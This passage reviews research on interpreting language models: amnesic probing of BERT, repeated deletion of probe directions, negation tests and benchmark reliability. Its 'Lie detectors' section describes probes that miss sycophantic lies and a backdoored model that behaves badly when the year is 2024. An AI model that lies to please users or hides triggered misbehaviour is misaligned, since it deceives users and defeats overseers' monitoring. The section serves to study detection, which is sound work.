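All of these methods ask how well, or how easily, a classifier can recover a property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, asked what happens to BERT's behaviour when the property is gone. They trained a linear probe on BERT's final vectors. Such a probe reads certain directions in the space of vectors, and it is easy to delete a direction w from a vector h:

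h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w

If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). The component the old probe used is now zero, but a new probe might recover the same information from the rest of the vector. So they trained another probe on what was left, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until a linear probe was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they passed the altered vectors to the part of BERT that predicts words.

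Deleting many directions would damage any model, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | BERT's accuracy without the property | BERT's accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
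| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The first row is the clearest evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. Without that information, it tended to replace grammatical words with other kinds of word: "and" became "rotate" and "of" became "say". The result for grammatical relations is much harder to interpret, because the procedure deleted 738 of the 768 dimensions in each vector and random deletion did almost as much harm.

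Phrase boundaries show the difference between information that a probe can decode and information that a model uses. A probe found the start of a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for guessing, yet BERT predicted words slightly better after the researchers deleted this information. In that test, however, the words BERT was predicting were visible in its input. When the researchers hid them, as in BERT's training, deleting phrase starts lowered BERT's score by 0.8 points and deleting phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for deleting random directions. Deletions in the middle layers had a larger effect. BERT may well use phrase boundaries in those layers and make little use of them by the last layer.

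Elazar and colleagues also report that a property's probe accuracy didn't correlate with its importance to BERT. They tested only six properties, so this is weak evidence, and the phrase-boundary result supports the point better.

Rogers and colleagues recommended amnesic probing as a way to find out what information BERT uses. It targets information wherever it lies in a layer's vectors, so a second copy in the same layer is less likely to hide the effect of removing it. This partly avoids the weakness of disabling attention heads. But amnesic probing only removes information that a linear probe can find, and it may remove related information too.

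The survey doesn't seem to have inspired the method, since Elazar and colleagues cite it only as a general summary of research on BERT. They cite Hewitt and Liang, and Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues, for the argument that decodable information may go unused. Ravichander and colleagues had found that models encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require.

Li and colleagues ran a rougher version of this test on GPT-2, using the semantic roles that Kovaleva and colleagues had studied in BERT. They removed the 96 heads, out of 144, that mattered most for identifying semantic roles, and GPT-2's prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, rose from 3.42 to 7.04. Removing 96 heads at random raised it to 6.94, so losing semantic roles seemed to add almost no extra error. This fits the idea that language models don't rely much on semantic roles, but removing two thirds of the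 heads damages the model so badly that a small difference is hard to trust.

### Deleting one direction is not enough

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that deleting only the direction a probe found doesn't show whether the model needs the information. Many researchers take this shortcut, concluding that the model needs the information if its performance drops and doesn't need it if performance holds up.

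Suppose a vector contains the same number twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that direction leaves (0, y). The model's performance collapses if the model also reads the first copy, but doesn't change if it reads the second. Either way, a new probe can still find y in the second copy.

Jiang found the same thing in small transformers and other sequence models trained on simple tasks, such as tracking whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. After deleting one direction, Jiang trained a new probe, and in 58 of 60 runs its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original. On a task that involves counting open brackets, deleting one direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, although a new probe could still predict the answer perfectly.

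Jiang then deleted directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues had done, and found that the information that had looked unused was essential. On two of the tasks, deleting one direction had reduced the models' performance by at most 4.9%. Repeated deletion removed between 78% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases, while deleting as many random directions removed at most 4%.

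One exception was a run in which Jiang erased everything a linear probe could read at a layer, yet the model solved the task as well as before. In larger pre-trained models, the procedure often reached its limit of 256 deletions before the probe failed. Still, the basic lesson is easy to apply, because training one new probe is enough to check whether a deletion has worked.

The two FrameNet heads may be like the two copies of y, since the experiment disabled only one head at a time. Jiang builds on work by Elazar and colleagues and doesn't cite the survey or the study of those heads.

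### Lie detectors

Researchers now train similar probes on chatbots to detect false statements and lies. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 when the test data resembled the training data, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But the probes failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on another unusual kind of lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, so it tended to get them backwards.

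One possible reason is that truth usually correlates with other properties that a probe could be detecting instead. Chatbots are trained to be honest, so a true answer is normally also the likely one. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a dataset that separates truth from likelihood. Its prompts contain questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards those answers, which makes the model more likely to answer the next question wrongly. A probe that tracks likelihood will then classify false answers as true. The study uses this and two similar datasets to investigate why many probes miss falsehoods when a model is playing a role. Like a control task, these datasets test what else a probe could have learned, but they are more demanding because the misleading clue now points to the wrong answer.

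How much this matters depends on what the probe is for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model with a hidden trigger. The model behaves well when the year is 2023 and badly when it is 2024, and a simple linear probe detected the bad behaviour almost perfectly. A probe used only as an alarm has to keep working on new data, including kinds of deception its designers didn't think of. It doesn't matter whether the model uses the direction the probe reads, or even whether the probe is complex. Someone who claims that the direction is part of how the model deceives also needs evidence that changing it changes the model's behaviour.

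Barez and colleagues consider it inappropriate to claim that a model uses a property on the basis of probing alone. This is very close to the survey's position, but they credit the warning to Hewitt and Liang and to a 2022 review by Yonatan Belinkov, and mention the survey only in their history of the field. They also define amnesic probing by the formula for deleting a single direction, though they explain elsewhere that the full method repeats this step. A reader who used only the formula would make the mistake that Jiang describes.

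Evidence that a model uses the information a probe detects can't replace testing the probe on new data either. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a probe whose direction seemed to affect the model's behaviour. The probe failed the study's tests of accuracy and generalization, so it would be a poor lie detector even if the model uses that direction.

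## A negation test with eighteen sentence pairs

A fill-in-the-blank test doesn't add a classifier, or probe, that could learn the answer by itself. But its results depend on which sentences the researchers choose, and how many. In 2020, Rumshisky and her co-authors reported that BERT doesn't understand negation, based on 18 pairs of sentences. Her group later tested about forty times as many pairs and revised part of the finding.

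### Ettinger's tests

Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, gave BERT sentences from earlier experiments on people. The negation test has a pair of sentences for each of 18 nouns, such as "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___". For this pair, Ettinger compared how likely BERT rated "bird" and "tree" in each sentence. BERT preferred the true word in all of the affirmative sentences and in none of the negated ones. People show the same problem to a small degree. In a 1983 study, an early brain response to "bird" after "A robin is not a" was the kind seen when a word is expected.

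BERT did better on negated sentences that someone might actually say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy", and its larger version preferred the true ending in all of them. Ettinger suspected that such sentences are more common in BERT's training text. The extra set had only 16 items, some of them deliberately unnatural, and Ettinger acknowledged that all the test sets were small.

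In their survey, Rogers and colleagues repeated the main result in a bolded sentence that leaves out the exception for natural sentences. They also misreported a related result, writing that BERT's predictions didn't change when Ettinger shuffled the words or removed the subject or object. Ettinger's figures show that many predictions did change. In a test of commonsense inference, the larger BERT's first choice was right for 35.3% of the items, but for only 17.4% after Ettinger shuffled the words in each item's first sentence.

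Another test reversed people's roles, asking BERT to complete both "which customer the waitress had ___" and "which waitress the customer had ___". Replacing the object with a generic word cut the larger BERT's accuracy from 37.5% to 18.2%, though the smaller BERT's accuracy barely changed. BERT was therefore using word order at least some of the time, which removes one of the main pieces of evidence for the survey's suggestion that it may not need syntax.

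### Forty times as many sentences

In *Life after BERT* (2022), Lialin, Zhao and colleagues, with Rumshisky as last author, ran Ettinger's tests on more models. They warned that sets of fewer than 100 examples have very little statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference.

To compare two models, one can count the sentences that only one of them gets right. Suppose there are five, and the first model gets all of them. If the models were equally good, each of the five could have gone either way, so the probability of a split this lopsided is

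2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

The p-value is above 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. One model's lead of five sentences out of 18, or 28 percentage points, could still be due to chance.

Individual scores were unreliable too. BERT got 52.9% on the commonsense test when the sentences ended with a full stop and 3% when they didn't. One version of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, scored 27.8% on the negated sentences, at least partly by accident. It predicted "vegetable" after both "An ant is a" and "An ant is not a", which made the second sentence true.

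Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023), in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, then built two bigger negation sets. For the first, they showed GPT-3 a few examples, asked for more, and threw out 87.5% of the output, mostly duplicates, which left 750 pairs. For the second, they filled in the template "A ___ is a ___" from published lists of words and categories, which gave 770 pairs. They tested 22 models on both sets.

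| | Original (18 pairs) | Written by GPT-3 (750) | Template (770) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base: sensitivity | 16.7% | 35.9% | 53.5% |
| BERT-large: sensitivity | 33.3% | 40.3% | 53.5% |
| BERT-base: accuracy | 100% | 55.3% | 58.4% |
| BERT-large: accuracy | 100% | 53.8% | 65.1% |
| Power to separate the top two models | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

Sensitivity here is the percentage of pairs for which the model's top prediction changed when the researchers added "not". Accuracy is the percentage of affirmative sentences for which the expected word was among the model's top five predictions.

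BERT-base's original sensitivity of 16.7% is 3 pairs out of 18. If we treat the pairs as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 41%, which is wide enough to include the 35.9% on the GPT-3 set. The group's two papers also report different results for the original 18 pairs. RoBERTa-large changed its prediction in 33% of them according to the 2022 paper and in 50% according to the 2023 paper. The 2023 paper doesn't explain the difference.

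### A changed prediction can still be wrong

Shivagunde and colleagues concluded in 2023 that small test sets might have skewed earlier findings about negation. That is fair, but their results don't overturn Ettinger's, because she tested whether BERT preferred a true word to a false one, while they measured only whether the top prediction changed.

In one of Ettinger's own examples, the larger BERT's top prediction was "bird" for "A robin is a" and "robin" for "A robin is not a". This pair would count towards sensitivity because the prediction changed, even though "A robin is not a robin" is false. Similarly, the smallest GPT-2 changed its prediction in 66.7% of the original pairs but got none of the affirmative sentences right. So BERT's predictions change in response to "not" more often than the 18 pairs suggested, but we still can't tell from this how often it handles the word correctly.

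Some of the other figures are hard to trust. T5-large, a Google model, has a sensitivity of 44.0% on the template set and 0.0% on the GPT-3 set, which looks more like a measurement error than a real result about negation. All four versions of GPT-2 scored 0% on the old affirmative sentences and between 38% and 64% on the new ones. The template set has the same form as the original, so the testing procedure probably changed as well.

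The power figures also need care because they describe accuracy, not sensitivity. Three models tied at 100% on the original set, so there was no difference between the top two to detect. On the template set, GPT-3 led BERT-large by only 0.8 points, a gap so small that adding sentences helps little. On the GPT-3 set, the top two scores in the paper's table are 2.4 points apart, but the paper estimates that the smallest difference this set can reliably detect is about 15 points. A power of 1.00 is hard to reconcile with that estimate unless the team compared a different pair of models.

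The new sentences also have weaknesses. In the GPT-3 set, "animal" is the answer three times as often as "tree", so a model that favours common categories has an advantage. Many sentences have several good answers. When two people completed 100 sentences from each set with one word, they gave the expected answer 58.5% of the time on the template set and 45.5% on the GPT-3 set. Part of BERT's fall in accuracy may therefore come from reasonable answers that were not on the answer key.

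This problem is much worse for the role-reversal test, which the team enlarged from 44 pairs to 750. People matched the expected verb only 10% of the time, and their agreement with each other was 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance. The paper emphasizes that GPT-3 wrote these sentences but could solve only 24.6% of them. Because people rarely gave the expected verb either, GPT-3's score is weak evidence about whether it understood who did what to whom.

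### Shortcuts

More sentences don't help if a model can get the right answers by using shortcuts in the data. Rogers and colleagues argued in the survey that training reinforces whatever improves the score, so there is no reason to expect BERT not to learn such shortcuts.

Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao's 2019 study of arguments, which the survey cites, is a good example, and the shortcut involves negation. Each item gives a claim and a reason, and the model has to pick the assumption that connects them. The claim might be that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that all other search engines do. BERT got 77% of such items right, close to the score of untrained people.

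But the right option contained "not" more often than the wrong one, so a model could do well without considering the argument. Niven and Kao added a reversed copy of each item. For example, when the claim is changed to say that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right assumption becomes that other search engines all redirect to Google. With these copies added, "not" appeared equally often in right and wrong answers, and BERT's accuracy fell to about chance.

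Rumshisky's group tried to build a dataset with fewer shortcuts. *Getting Closer to AI Complete Question Answering* (Rogers, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2020) introduced QuAIL, a reading test with about 15,000 multiple-choice questions on 800 texts. The texts come equally from fiction, news, blogs and personal stories, and many are obscure enough that a model is unlikely to have seen the facts in pre-training. Each question is labelled as one of nine types, so researchers can see which kind of reasoning a model fails at. Three types depend on the text alone, such as questions about the order of events. Five also need general knowledge, such as questions about how long an event probably took. Questions of the ninth type can't be answered from the text or general knowledge, so the right choice is "not enough information". For example, in a story in which a hunter shoots his bitten companion, the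 reader can't know what happened to the body.

The team tested seven systems. The one that did best on the most similar earlier dataset lost up to 30% in accuracy on QuAIL. That suggests the earlier dataset was easier, but not all of the drop is a failure of reasoning. People's agreement with the answer key was 0.60 overall, where 1 is perfect, and 0.25 on the unanswerable questions. Agreement on the unanswerable questions rose to 0.83 when the test left out questions that need general knowledge. People could evidently tell what the text said, but they disagreed about when a guess was good enough. Of 180 questions validated by the method used for most of the texts, 16.7% had faults, usually more than one correct answer.

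Prasanna and colleagues had a similar suspicion about GLUE after their pruning experiment, in which even the discarded parts of BERT did fairly well once retrained. They thought the tasks were more likely to be learnable without much linguistic knowledge than the discarded parts were to contain it. Another of their results makes this convincing for some GLUE tasks but not others. They fine-tuned a pruned BERT that started from random values, with no pre-training. It scored 0.78 on the sentiment of film reviews, where always giving the most common answer scores 0.51. But it scored 0.00 on judging whether sentences are grammatical, where the discarded parts of the pre-trained model scored 0.40.

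### How current models do

These scores are now out of date, and one of the group's conclusions has not held up. Lialin and colleagues found that none of the models they tested could combine facts without extra training. In one task, the models had to use three people's ages to say whether the first, second or third person was the oldest. Nearly all scored around 34%, no better than always choosing the most common answer. They suggested that existing pre-training methods can't teach this skill.

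That was a lot to conclude from models with at most 2.8 billion parameters, especially as most of them scored perfectly or nearly so after fine-tuning. The authors also noted that a question's wording can cause a model to fail. As a claim about what language models can do, the conclusion is now plainly wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a gold-medal performance by language models at the world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest whose problems take far more steps than ranking three ages. The narrower claim about pre-training is harder to check, because current models receive a lot of further training and can work through a problem before answering.

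Kelly's team at Google built an exam of 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four (an original and three close variants), and gave it to 18 models. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the team required consistent answers across repeated tries and variants, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

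Some of that fall is expected, because a model with a 97% chance of being right each time would get four independent questions all right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Kelly and colleagues also made the models look worse by keeping only original questions that at least one model had failed in testing. Still, a single try would have hidden the unreliability, much as a single set of 18 pairs hid how uncertain BERT's score was.

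One exam question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture do *not* have steam rising from them, and several models get it wrong. They may have miscounted the mugs or missed the steam rather than misunderstood "not", since visual perception accounts for 73% of all wrong answers on the exam. The exam also has 52 text questions that test strict instructions, including negative ones. A model that ignored "not" as consistently as BERT did on Ettinger's simple sentences would probably have trouble reaching 96%.

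Newer tests still have the faults that Rumshisky's group encountered. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that changing the surface form of questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam, lowered six models' accuracy by an average of 7.0 points, which suggests that the models partly recognized the originals. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found incorrect or physically impossible reference answers for 16 of the 99 physics questions it examined from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, has only five questions in each category, so one answer can change a model's category score by 20 points.
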